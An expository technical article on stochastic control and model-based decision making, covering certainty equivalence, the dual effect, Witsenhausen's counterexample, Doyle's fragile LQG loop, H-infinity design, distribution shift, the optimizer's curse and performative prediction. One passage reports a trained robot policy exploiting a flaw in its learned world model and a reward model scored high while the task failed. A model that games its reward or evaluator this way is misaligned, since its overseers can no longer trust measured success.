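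Certainty equivalence goes back to Herbert Simon and Henri Theil in the 1950s, but a precise definition came later. Older definitions replaced every random quantity with its mean. In *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, van de Water and Willems (1981) show that the result then depends on how the equations are written. Suppose a growth factor is 1 or 9 with equal probability, so its mean is 5. If the same factor is written as the square of a number that is 1 or 3, replacing that number with its mean, 2, gives a factor of 4. Van de Water and Willems instead find the best action for each possible outcome of the uncertain quantities, including future noise, and average those actions, weighting each by the probability of its outcome given the observations. They prove that this average is the optimal action for the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem.

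### Actions that change what the agent will know

The cart's sensor is equally noisy everywhere, but many real sensors are not. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) gives a small example. An agent can stay at 0 or move to 2, and in either case its predicted position has an error variance of 2. The sensor noise at position x has variance 1 + x². If the agent stays, the noise variance is 1 and a reading reduces the error variance to 0.67. If it moves, the noise variance is 5 and a reading reduces the error variance only to 1.43.

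An action has a dual effect when it influences how uncertain the agent will be later, in addition to its effect on the world. An agent may act mainly to learn, which control theorists call probing. In *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) define a control as having no dual effect of second order if the error covariance, given everything observed and done, doesn't depend on past actions.

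Their theorem keeps the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but allows any sensor, however nonlinear. Under these conditions, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of cost weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. The "if" half follows from the same argument as for the cart. The policy could influence the cost of imperfect sensing only through the error covariance, so if the actions can't change the covariance, the agent only needs to minimize the last part of the cost.

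The condition is useful for certification because it concerns only the dynamics and the sensor. A certifier could establish from the world model alone, without seeing the cost weights, that reusing the rule for a known state is optimal. By the "only if" half, a dual effect would prove that reuse is suboptimal for at least some weights.

### A sensor that reports only a sign

That second half turned out to be false. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that if the certainty-equivalent action is always best, then the future loss from imperfect sensing either doesn't depend on the current action or happens to be lowest at that action. They ruled out the coincidence by arguing that the certainty-equivalent action changes with R, the penalty on acting, while the action that minimizes the sensing loss does not. Almost fifty years later, Derpich and Yüksel pointed out that when the estimate is zero, the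 certainty-equivalent action is zero for any R, so the argument doesn't rule out the coincidence in that case.

Their counterexample has a single number as its state and lasts three steps. In a simple version, the initial state x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and at each step the state changes by the agent's action plus noise of variance 1. The sensor returns zero at odd steps, whatever the state is, and only the sign of the state at even steps.

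At step 1 the agent has learned nothing, so its estimate is 0 and the certainty-equivalent action is to do nothing. But the action affects what the agent will learn. If u₁ = 0, the next state is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its sign reduces the variance from 2 to 0.73 on average. If u₁ = 2, the next state is positive about 92 percent of the time, so its sign is less informative and a variance of 1.41 remains. The control therefore has a dual effect. Doing nothing is still the best action, because it incurs the smallest penalty and provides the most information. At step 2 no later reading can help with a decision, so the certainty-equivalent action is again the best. Certainty equivalence therefore holds for every choice of weights.

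The example relies on symmetry. If x₁ had mean 0.5, the most informative action would be −0.5, which centres the next state on zero. The certainty-equivalent action would be closer to zero because the objective penalises larger actions, and the best action would lie between the two.

*Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) gives a less accidental way for the dual effect and certainty equivalence to coexist. The agent has to learn an unknown multiplier θ from readings equal to θu plus noise, so larger inputs u teach it more. If its uncertainty about θ has variance 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance at 1, and an input of 2 reduces it to 0.2. The certainty-equivalent input is still the best choice at that step if it minimizes the immediate cost and the expected future cost doesn't depend on how much the agent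 learns. Under some regularity conditions, the future costs with this property are exactly the solutions of a heat equation. One example is a future cost equal to the average of θ² given what the agent knows. A reading can raise or lower that average, but the expected change is zero. The proof covers a single step, not a whole sequence of decisions.

Derpich and Yüksel also argue that the 1974 condition is too demanding, because it covers every possible sequence of actions, including absurd ones. Their replacement condition only has to hold across a set of policies that contains an optimal policy and the certainty-equivalent one. If the average error covariance at each step is the same for every policy in the set, the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal.

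They illustrate this with a sensor that is exact while the state is within some distance M of zero and noisy beyond it. In the cart's case, M is 4 cm, the cart starts within 1 cm of its target, and each knock moves it at most 1 cm. If the policy pushes the cart back a third of its distance from the target each time, the cart stays within 1 + 1/(1 − 2/3) = 4 cm, where the sensor is exact. The policy therefore does as well as one that always has the exact state, and no policy with less information could do better. However, a push of more than 8 cm could take the cart out of the exact range and make its estimates worse, and that possibility is enough to violate the 1974 condition.

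The relaxed condition covers more systems, but it makes the estimator's certificate less independent of the policy. Under the old condition, a supplier could vouch for the accuracy of the estimates whatever the agent did. Here the estimates are exact only if the policy keeps the cart within 4 cm, so certifying them also requires evidence that the policy will do so.

### Safety and wrong models

All these theorems concern the lowest average cost, not safety. With the original sensor and the best policy, the cart's position has variance 2.8, so the cart is more than 5 cm from its target in about three steps in a thousand. If there is a wall 5 cm away, the cart will eventually hit it, and the policy is still optimal because the cost x² includes no extra penalty for hitting the wall.

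Safety depends on the cart's actual position. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) therefore defines safety as keeping the true state within a safe set, and its goal is a controller that does this using an estimator with a known error bound. Gaussian errors are unbounded, so a guarantee for the cart would have to allow some probability of failure. A safe rule usually also needs a margin for estimation error, as the braking car's did, but certainty equivalence doesn't include one.

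The proof also assumes that the world model is correct. Suppose the cart's wheels slip, so that a push moves it only 90 percent as far as the model predicts. The actual and predicted effects of the push no longer cancel, and the next estimation error is ½(ε + w − v) − 0.05u. The accuracy of the estimates now depends on the policy. The displacement also affects the estimation error, so the separate stability checks are no longer valid. Kreidl sets aside robustness to modelling errors as a different problem, and Doyle's example shows that an optimal controller of this kind may tolerate almost no modelling error.

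## Where the separation of estimation and control fails

The separation theorem for linear systems assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how much it learns, that a single memory holds every observation, that the world model is correct, and that the goal is to minimize an average loss. Real agents often break at least one of these conditions. The estimator and the control rule may then each pass their own checks but still perform badly together, or even make the system unstable.

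### Acting in order to learn

Suppose that a cart starts at its target and drifts 3.5 units at each of two steps. The agent sees the cart's position exactly and can push against the drift, but it doesn't know how strongly, or even in which direction, a push moves the cart. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a system of this kind:

next position = 0.7 × position + b × push + 3.5 + noise

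The noise has variance 0.2. In one case, the unknown gain b has mean 0 and variance 0.5. The cost is half the sum of the squared positions after each of the two steps, plus a tenth of the sum of the squared pushes.

A certainty-equivalent agent treats b as 0, concludes that pushing is useless, and does nothing. The cart's movement then carries no information about b, so the agent does nothing at the second step either. Its average cost is 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated 10,000 runs for each candidate first push and found that the best was 1.67, in either direction. The resulting movement reduces the variance of b from 0.5 to about 0.06, so the agent knows fairly well how to push at the second step. This first push adds about 1.0 to the cost of the first step and takes about 7.5 off the cost of the second, for a total of 17.60.

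This is called probing, an idea that goes back to A. A. Feldbaum's theory of dual control from the 1960s, in which a controller has to steer a system and investigate it with the same actions. Uncertainty can also call for a smaller push, which Bar-Shalom and Tse call caution. If b has mean −0.5, a certainty-equivalent agent makes a first push of 5.30, which would leave the cart at about 0.85 if b were exactly −0.5. But the push also multiplies the error in b, so the cart's position has a standard deviation of about 3.8. The best first push is less than half of 5.30.

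| Case | Certainty-equivalent first push | Average cost | Best first push | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain 0 | 0 | 24.10 | 1.67 | 17.60 |
| Mean gain −0.5 | 5.30 | 17.18 | 2.46 | 12.50 |
| Mean gain −0.5, weaker drift, no penalty on the first position | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

In the last case, the only penalty for experimenting at the first step is the effort of pushing, and the best push is 2.5 times as large as the certainty-equivalent one.

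The second case shows how a split certificate can fail. An analyst who checks the certainty-equivalent rule in a model where b is exactly −0.5 will predict an average cost of about 7.1, but the real average is 17.2. Checking each part separately would not have revealed a mistake, because the estimate of b was unbiased and the rule was optimal for a known gain.

Computing the best policy is rarely possible for larger problems, and approximations often leave out probing. In the case with mean gain 0, four of the five approximate methods that Bar-Shalom and Tse compared chose a first push of zero. The fifth, their own, chose a push of 2.40, with a cost of 18.70. It adds two terms to the cost that a push would have without uncertainty: a caution term for the uncertainty that the push will amplify, and a probing term for the uncertainty that will remain when the agent next decides. To calculate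 the probing term, the policy's designer has to know how each possible push will change the estimator's variance. But the method did worse than simpler ones in several of the other cases, where caution mattered more than probing.

### Two controllers without a shared memory

In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem whose best policy is nonlinear, even though the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. Many researchers had expected the best policy to be linear under those conditions. The problem is unusual only in that two controllers act in turn and the second doesn't know what the first observed.

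The initial state x₀ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The first controller sees x₀ exactly and adds a push u₁, so the state becomes x₁ = x₀ + u₁. The second controller sees only y = x₁ + v, where the noise v has variance 1, and subtracts u₂, which leaves x₂ = x₁ − u₂. The cost is

J = k² E[u₁²] + E[x₂²],

where E means the average. One controller therefore has perfect information but pays for its pushes, and the other pushes for free but sees poorly. If the second controller also knew x₀, the cost would be zero: the first would do nothing and the second would subtract x₀.

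Researchers usually study the case k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the cost is 0.9615, because the second can only estimate the state from its noisy reading. If the first controller cancels x₀ entirely, the cost is k²σ² = 1. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) gives a closed formula for the best linear policy in this case, which has a cost of 0.96. The first controller can achieve this cost by canceling either about 4 percent or about 96 percent of x₀.

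A crude nonlinear policy has a much lower cost. The first controller moves the state to +4 if x₀ is positive and to −4 if it is negative. The second controller subtracts 4 if its reading is positive and −4 if it is negative, so it makes an error only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction. Zhu and Başar calculate that the first controller's moves add less than 0.3634 to the cost, because x₀ is often not far from 4 or −4, and that the second controller's errors add less than 0.0108, so the total is below 0.3742.

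Witsenhausen's policy used the levels 5 and −5 and had a cost of 0.404. Policies with more levels have lower costs, and the lowest known is about 0.167. A search algorithm from 2017 set that record, according to *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives* (Tseng, 2019). Tseng made the search about thirty times faster.

The push u₁ moves the state and also helps the second controller estimate it, by placing it at one of a few values that are easy to distinguish despite the noise. The best estimator for the second controller therefore depends on the first controller's policy. If the first policy is linear, the best estimate is a fixed fraction of y, but under the two-level policy it is close to 4 times the sign of y.

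A controller from one solution can perform badly when paired with a controller from another. If the first controller uses the levels 4 and −4 but the second uses the estimator from the linear solution that cancels 4 percent, the cost is about 1.31, which is worse than either controller working alone. With the opposite pairing, the cost is about 9.0. Both costs are higher than that of either original pair, so a certificate for one controller has to specify the other's policy.

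*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) determines exactly when a linear policy is optimal. It is always optimal if σ is at most ½. For larger σ, k must reach a threshold, which is about 1.98 at σ = 5 and penalizes pushing almost a hundred times as heavily as in the standard case. Below the threshold, the ratio of x₁ to x₀ under any optimal first policy does not approach a limit as x₀ grows, and no finite formula built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms can describe the policy exactly, even piece by piece.

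That result rules out writing down an exactly optimal policy, but it doesn't rule out a useful certificate. The bound of 0.3742 is already proved for a simple pair of policies, and Lu and Li note that their theorem doesn't determine how much performance a simple approximation must lose. However, the proof of the bound applies to the pair and doesn't divide into separate statements about the estimator and the first controller that someone could reuse with other partners.

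Zhu and Başar added a third controller to the problem, so the middle one has to read one signal and send another with the same push. They computed the best linear policies for different variances of x₀. Below a variance of about 21.9, the first controller does nearly all the cancelling. Between 21.9 and 28.2, the first two share it, and above 28.2 the last does almost all of it. The policies jump at these two values, so a small change in the world model's estimate of the variance can completely change how the controllers should divide the cancelling.

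### An actuator 1 percent too strong

With one controller, one memory and no probing, the separation theorem gives the best design for the model, but it doesn't cover what happens if the model is slightly wrong. When the controller measures the whole state, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable even if the actuator's response is off by a factor of two (6 decibels) in either direction, or lags by up to 60 degrees (a sixth of a cycle). *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margin of error is guaranteed when a Kalman filter estimates the state instead.

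Doyle's counterexample has two state variables. With a dot for the rate of change over time, it is:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

The true gain of the actuator is m, and the estimator and controller are both designed for m = 1. The disturbance w has intensity σ (a different σ from Witsenhausen's), and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller sets u to −f times the estimate of x₁ + x₂, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal estimator corrects both estimated variables at a rate of d times the difference between the sensor reading and its predicted value, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 60, both square roots are 8, so f = d = 10.

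A system is stable if all the roots of its characteristic polynomial have negative real parts, because the roots are the rates at which deviations grow. When m = 1, the controller and the estimator each have the polynomial s² + 8s + 1, with roots of about −0.13 and −7.9. Both parts are stable, and the polynomial of the whole loop is the product of their polynomials.

When m differs from 1, the polynomial no longer factors this way. Its last two coefficients become

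- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df = 16 + 200(m − 1) for the term in s
- 1 + (1 − m)df = 1 + 100(1 − m) for the constant term.

Stability requires both to be positive, so m must be between 0.92 and 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93. An actuator just over 1 percent stronger than in the model destabilizes the loop, even though both parts of the loop are optimal. If the actuator is 2 percent too strong, small deviations double about every 16 units of time.

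Given the exact state, the same controller is stable for every m above 0.2. The fragility comes from connecting the controller to the estimator. Suppose the actuator delivers a steady extra push of 1 that the estimator doesn't account for. The estimator attributes part of the resulting movement to other causes, and its estimate of x₁ + x₂ settles 10 units from the true value. The controller multiplies that error by 10, so the command changes by 100 in the same direction as the extra push. If the actuator is 1 percent too strong, that change reproduces the original push of 1. Above 1 percent, the error grows with each cycle.

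Larger values of q and σ increase both multipliers and can make the tolerance as small as one likes. With f = d = 10,000, an excess of one part in a hundred million is enough to destabilize the loop. Doyle pointed out that this contradicted some engineering folklore. Designers had often lowered the penalty on pushing or assumed more disturbance to make a loop less sensitive to errors, but in this example both changes make it more fragile.

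### Designing for the worst disturbance

A natural response to this fragility is to ask for a guarantee against every disturbance, including one that an opponent chooses, instead of averaging over random noise. In H-infinity control, the designer picks a limit γ and looks for a stabilizing controller that keeps the size of the penalized errors below γ times the size of the disturbance that causes them. The size of a signal here is the square root of its total squared value over time.

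Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and colleagues (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, proved that, under standard technical assumptions, such a controller exists exactly when three conditions hold:

1. An equation for the control problem has a suitable solution X, which means that a controller with full information could meet the limit.
2. A similar equation for the estimation problem has a suitable solution Y.
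3. The spectral radius of XY, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue, is less than γ².

The conditions on X and Y can be checked separately, but the last one couples them. A one-dimensional example shows how much it matters. Let the position x of a cart change at the rate u + w, where u is the agent's command and w is a disturbance, and let the sensor read x + v. The penalized errors are x and u, and the opponent chooses both w and v. The two equations then have the same solution,

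X = Y = 1/√(1 − 1/γ²),

which exists for every γ above 1. The product XY is 1/(1 − 1/γ²), and this is less than γ² only if γ² is more than 2. For any γ between 1 and about 1.41, the control problem and the estimation problem each have a solution, but no controller working from the sensor can meet the limit. At γ = 1.2, for example, XY is about 3.27 and γ² is only 1.44.

The coupling condition is easier to understand if the problem is treated as a game. The opponent's score is the total squared error it causes, minus γ² times the total squared disturbance it uses. Starting from a displacement e, it can score at most Xe² against a controller that sees the state. To create a displacement e that the sensor readings don't reveal, it must first give up at least γ²e²/Y. The coupling condition requires this loss to be larger than the possible gain of Xe². At γ = 1.2, the opponent gives up 0.80 to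 hide a displacement of 1 and can then gain up to 1.81, so it can raise its score by deceiving the estimator. At γ = 1.5, it gives up 1.68 and gains at most 1.34, so deceiving the estimator lowers its score.

The opponent misleads the estimator in whatever way does the most damage, so the estimator has to take the control objective into account. For average costs, the best estimate of any quantity comes from the same state estimate, whatever the controller does with it. In the worst-case problem, as Doyle and colleagues stress, the best estimator depends on which output it is estimating. The equation for Y includes the penalized errors. The estimator also uses X to predict the worst disturbance, and multiplies its correction by a factor that depends on both X and Y. In the cart example this factor is 1/(1 − XY/γ²), which is 5 at γ = 1.5 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.41.

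A supplier therefore can't build this estimator knowing only the dynamics and the sensor. If the customer changes the penalty on position, the estimator changes too, even with the same cart and sensor. As γ increases, the coupling weakens, and one standard solution, the central controller, approaches the average-cost controller, whose parts do separate. For this cart, the average-cost controller amplifies the worst disturbance by a factor of 2.41. The best worst-case designs bring that factor as close to 1.41 as desired, but their estimation and control are more tightly coupled.

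### Stating tolerances and paying for them

In Doyle's 1978 example, one could truthfully certify that the estimator's error shrinks to zero if the actuator is exactly as modelled, and that the control loop tolerates a wide range of actuator gains if the state is known exactly. Neither assumption holds once the estimator and controller are connected, and neither certificate specifies how far its assumption can be off before the guarantee fails.

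Each supplier could state the missing multiplier for its own part. The estimator's supplier could state that an unmodelled steady push of 1 shifts the estimate by 10, and the controller's supplier could state that an estimation error of 1 shifts the command by 10. Anyone joining the parts could then multiply these two numbers by the actuator's relative error and check that the result is below 1. In this example the check is sufficient, because the loop amplifies time-varying errors less than steady ones. It allows actuator errors of up to 1 percent in either direction, which is the exact limit for an actuator that is too strong but stricter than necessary for one that is too weak. Assume-guarantee contracts include such tolerances in each component's guarantee.

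To make the tolerance larger, engineers usually give up some optimality. Doyle suggested designing the filter as if the system had more noise than it does. Suppose the designer adds fictitious noise of intensity 15 to the actuator in the example. The filter then relies less on its prediction of what a push will do and more on the sensor. An unmodelled push of 1 now shifts the estimate by about 2.6 instead of 10, and the loop is stable for gains between 0.85 and almost 1.04, compared with 0.93 and 1.01 before. If the actuator behaves exactly as modelled, the average cost is about 17 percent higher than the optimum.

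Engineers developed this idea into a method called loop transfer recovery. In Doyle's example, adding more fictitious noise brings the tolerance ever closer to that of the controller with perfect information, but the average penalty the controller is designed to minimise rises without limit. The designer has to decide how much modelling error the loop should tolerate, which requires an estimate of that error from whoever checks the world model. Doyle advised designers to test the margins of each design, because the theory guarantees none in advance.

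## Why a model's accuracy depends on the policy that uses it

A designer who adds fictitious noise to a filter needs a rough estimate of the model's error. That estimate usually comes from tests in which a particular policy chose the actions, and it can be wrong for a different policy. The new policy may take the system into situations that the tests rarely covered. If developers optimized the new policy inside the model, it will favour actions that look better in the model than they really are. People who deal with the agent may also change their behaviour once it acts differently.

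### States that the tests rarely reached

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the first problem with a helicopter. Engineers fit a model to flights in which an expert stays near the desired path, then compute a controller from the model. Although the model's error on its training data is small, the controller flies poorly because it strays into regions where the model has little data and predicts badly.

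Suppose a delivery robot spends 1 percent of its test steps on a ramp, and its model is always wrong on the ramp and always right everywhere else. The model's average error is 0.01. If a new policy uses the ramp as a shortcut and spends half its steps there, the average error rises to 0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

Ross and Bagnell measure this with a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a combination of state and action and how often that combination appears in the test data. For the ramp the factor is 50. They prove a bound on how far a policy computed from the model can fall short of a rival policy. The bound is the loss from imperfect planning plus a term proportional to the model's average error times the sum of the two policies' mismatch factors. This bound is tight. The rival's factor is unavoidable, since no method can match a policy that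 spends its time where nobody collected data. The computed policy's factor is the main problem, because nobody knows that policy until the model is finished. If it visits a state that is missing from the test data, the factor is infinite and the average error no longer limits the shortfall.

One remedy is to test all states and actions equally often. This limits the factor to the number of state-action combinations, but that is still 5,000 for a robot with 1,000 positions and five actions. Ross and Bagnell prefer to alternate between collecting data and updating the model and policy. They run the current policy in the real system, add the new data to the old, refit the model, compute a new policy and repeat. Half of each batch comes from a fixed exploration scheme. Control engineers had long worked this way informally. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for this procedure no longer contains the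 computed policy's own factor. However, the model's accuracy figure now applies to a model and a policy that were developed together, and it doesn't transfer to a policy from another supplier.

### Optimizing against the model's mistakes

Equal testing doesn't remove the second problem. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate policies, each with a true failure rate of 20 percent. The model's estimates of those rates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 4 percentage points. If the developer picks the policy with the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 10 percent, half the true rate. It would average about 14 percent with 10 candidates and about 7 percent with 1,000.

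Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Before the choice, every candidate's estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of 4 points. The winner's estimate is biased downward because the winner was chosen for its low estimate, which is partly evidence of a lucky error. If the true failure rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 3 points around 20 percent, the candidate with the lowest estimate out of 100 really fails about 15.5 percent of the time. That is better than the average candidate, but the model predicts about 7.5 percent.

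Training a policy inside a learned model involves a much more extensive search than picking from a list, and the policy can learn to exploit a particular mistake in the model. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot arm learned to push a cube by practising in a learned video model. After the first round of training, the arm had settled on moving in front of the cube. The first version of the model represented this flaw too crudely to penalize it. The behaviour improved after the developers gave the model more data on near misses. Learned reward models have the same weakness. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training, although the robot never completed the task.

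The two problems also reinforce each other. Ross and Bagnell point out that a model may badly underestimate costs in regions with little data, and planning then steers the policy towards those regions.

A common remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting an allowance for model error before comparing options. Suppose the model gives a well-tested route an 80 percent chance of success, with an error of at most 2 points, and a barely tested one 90 percent, with an error of up to 30. A pessimistic agent compares 78 with 60 and takes the tested route. If the error limits are right, someone could also certify the 78 percent figure. But where a network has no data, its estimated error can be close to zero even when its prediction is wrong, and the agent then subtracts almost nothing. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), lists two well-known pessimistic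 methods, MOPO and COMBO, for agents that learn only from stored data.

The survey also describes MBPO, which limits how far ahead the model predicts so that errors have fewer steps to build up. Developers start these short imagined runs from states that real runs have reached. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts many of them close to the moments that decide a task, especially where the current policy has failed, and refits the model once on data from the improved policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, policies that began with one demonstration succeeded 40.5 percent of the time on average, and training in the model raised this to 69.5 percent. An earlier method that treated its model as an ordinary simulator reached 50.9 percent with the same budget of 2,500 runs per group of tasks, but it brought no improvement on the longest tasks.

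These are good results for training, but they are not a certificate. A short run has to end with an estimate of everything that happens afterwards, and Zhu and colleagues note that the bound must also include the error of that estimate. Refitting gives the model a valid accuracy figure for the latest policy, but the next round of optimization invalidates it. To get a figure that stays valid, a developer has to freeze the policy and then collect fresh data.

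### When the world reacts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection to the models that governments used to choose policies. Economists had estimated, for instance, how unemployment moved with inflation. Lucas argued that such relations depend on what people expect the government to do, so they can shift when the government changes its policy. A model that fits decades of data may therefore predict the effects of an untried policy poorly.

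*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized this kind of feedback for machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank charges applicants more interest if its model rates them as risky, which makes them more likely to default. We can illustrate the effect with numbers based on the paper's simplest formal case, a biased coin. Suppose half of the applicants look risky and default 70 percent of the time, while the other half look safe and default 30 percent of the time. The bank trains a model that forecasts exactly these rates. When the bank uses the forecasts to set interest rates, each group's default rate moves further from 50 percent, by a quarter of the distance between the forecast and 50. The default rates become 75 and 25 percent, so a model that was exact on all past data is now off by 5 percentage points for each group.

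If the bank retrains, the new forecasts of 75 and 25 change the rates to 76.25 and 23.75. The next round gives about 76.6 and 23.4, and the process settles at 76.7 and 23.3. Perdomo and colleagues call this a performatively stable point, meaning the model is the best one for the data its own use produces.

*Performative Prediction* proves when repeated retraining converges to a stable point, a model that further retraining leaves unchanged. Let ε be the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution moves for each unit of change in the model's parameters. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss function in the parameters, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Retraining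 multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1 and retraining converges to a single stable point. If ε is larger, or if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, the paper constructs cases in which retraining never converges.

A stable model may not have the lowest loss. If the bank instead forecasts 90% and 10%, the real rates become 80% and 20%. The forecasts are 10 points off, but their average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point, because exaggerated forecasts make customers more predictable. An accuracy target measured after deployment can therefore reward a model for changing people's behavior.

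Sharp cutoffs violate the condition on ε. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention schools that offer help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In an extreme version, every pupil with a forecast below 50 percent gets help and graduates, and every other pupil drops out. If the model forecasts 0 percent for everyone, all the pupils graduate. Retraining on that result gives a forecast of 100 percent, all the next pupils drop out, and the cycle repeats. No single forecast is stable. Farina and Perdomo show that choosing at random among several models avoids this instability, however people react. Here the school could use forecasts of 49.9 and 50 percent equally often. Half of the pupils would graduate, and no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on the resulting data.

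Stability helps a bank that keeps its lending rule. If the bank keeps the forecasts but changes how the interest it charges depends on them, the default rates change again.

Traffic involves the same feedback. Suppose a company checks its traffic model against recordings of human drivers, then deploys a car that leaves wide gaps and brakes whenever somebody cuts in. Drivers who notice this have a reason to cut in more often. If drivers took 1 in 100 opportunities to cut in in the recordings and now take 3 in 100, the model understates cut-ins by a factor of three, although it matched every recording. More testing before the launch would not have found the error, because the other drivers had not yet learned how the car behaves.

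### Why records of failure don't identify the cause

When a deployed agent does badly, its developers have to decide whether to repair the model or the decision rule. They can't determine which from the agent's own records, as Zhu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 with a construction that has only two steps.

In the first step, the agent opens one of three doors. In the second, it receives a reward of 100 in the good room and nothing in the bad room. Door A always leads to the bad room and door C always leads to the good one. Door B leads to the good room with probability p, which differs from world to world. The agent's model predicts that every door leads to the bad room. Under its decision rule, the agent compares only A and B and opens the one with the higher predicted reward, or A if they are equal.

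The agent therefore opens A and gets nothing, when it could have had 100. With a correct model, the same rule would have earned 100p on average by opening B. So 100p of the loss is due to the model, and the remaining 100(1 − p) is due to the rule, which never considers C. Correcting the model would recover the whole loss if p is 1 and none of it if p is 0.

Whatever the value of p, the record contains only the agent taking door A, entering the bad room and getting no reward, however many times the run is repeated. The model is exact on everything in that record, since it predicted that A leads to the bad room. So perfect accuracy on the states and actions an agent has visited does not rule out the model as the cause of the failure. Knowing the model and the rule in full, or seeing every run the agent imagined before choosing, doesn't help the investigator either.

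Trying an untested action a few times helps a model learn its result. Zhu and colleagues built 400 pairs of small worlds that differed only in the result of one untried action. Using records that didn't include the action, their method identified the right cause 50 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. After enough direct tests of the action, it was right every time.

### Acting only when the predicted gain exceeds the error

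Their remedy leaves the question of blame aside and asks whether a particular use of the model is justified. The agent has a reference action, the one it would take without the model. The model proposes an alternative and predicts a gain S. Let B be a bound on the model's error about this gain, and let ξ allow for the error from estimating S with a limited number of imagined runs. The agent switches only if

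S − B − ξ > 0.

Subtracting an error bound of 0.20 and a sampling allowance of 0.05 from a predicted gain of 0.30 leaves a margin of 0.05, so the agent switches from its reference action. If the error bound is 0.28, the margin is -0.03, so the agent keeps its reference action and the developers know which prediction to test next.

If the bounds hold in every state the agent can reach, the gated agent earns at least as much on average as the reference policy, because each switch has a positive expected gain and the gains add up over the run. Bounds measured on the reference policy's runs would not be enough, because switching takes the agent to states that policy seldom visits. In artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, an agent that acted on every positive forecast made a harmful change in 5.1 percent of 11,520 cases. The gate reduced this to 0.3 percent.

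Zhu and colleagues also tried the gate on language models that call software tools. For each request, the agent wrote a function call, and a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision and predicted its consequences. They applied every rule for accepting revisions to the same proposals. The table gives the share of requests that ended with a fully correct call, averaged over three benchmarks.

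| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the world model | 63% | 74% |
| Always accept its revision | 51% | 51% |
| Accept if the predicted gain is positive | 85% | 86% |
| Accept if the gain exceeds both error allowances | 92% | 92% |

Always trusting the model lowered success most on the BFCL v4 benchmark, from 69 to 22.5 percent for Llama and from 76 to 22 percent for Qwen. On the other two benchmarks, Llama's success rose by two and seven points, while Qwen's fell by four and twelve. A single verdict on whether this world model is reliable would have been wrong in at least one of these cases. For Llama, considering the predicted gain of each revision accounts for 21 of the 28 points of improvement, and the error allowances account for the other seven.

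The error bound in this experiment is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. Zhu and colleagues set it by measuring the model's errors on a fifth of the requests, and it holds with a chosen probability for new requests drawn in the same way. It would have to be recalibrated for new kinds of request, or for a new agent whose reference calls differ. The probability also covers all requests, not just those on which the gate accepts a revision, so a milder form of the optimizer's curse remains. If harmful acceptances make up at most 5 percent of all requests and the gate accepts 10 percent, up to half of the accepted revisions could be harmful.

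### Judging robots inside learned simulators

Testing a robot policy on real hardware is slow, so several groups now run the policy inside a video model. The policy receives a generated image and outputs an action, the model generates the next image from that action, and the cycle repeats. This directly tests whether a world model stays accurate for policies other than the ones that supplied its data.

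*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, has the largest comparison with real trials among these studies. The team adapted the Veo 2 video model to predict what four cameras on a two-armed robot would see. In this simulator, the team ran eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people judged the results. The team compared these results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies well, and its predicted success rates rose with the real ones.

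The team then edited the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the best policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. The simulator correctly predicted that the unfamiliar object would reduce success the most. But in both experiments it predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved, and it sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

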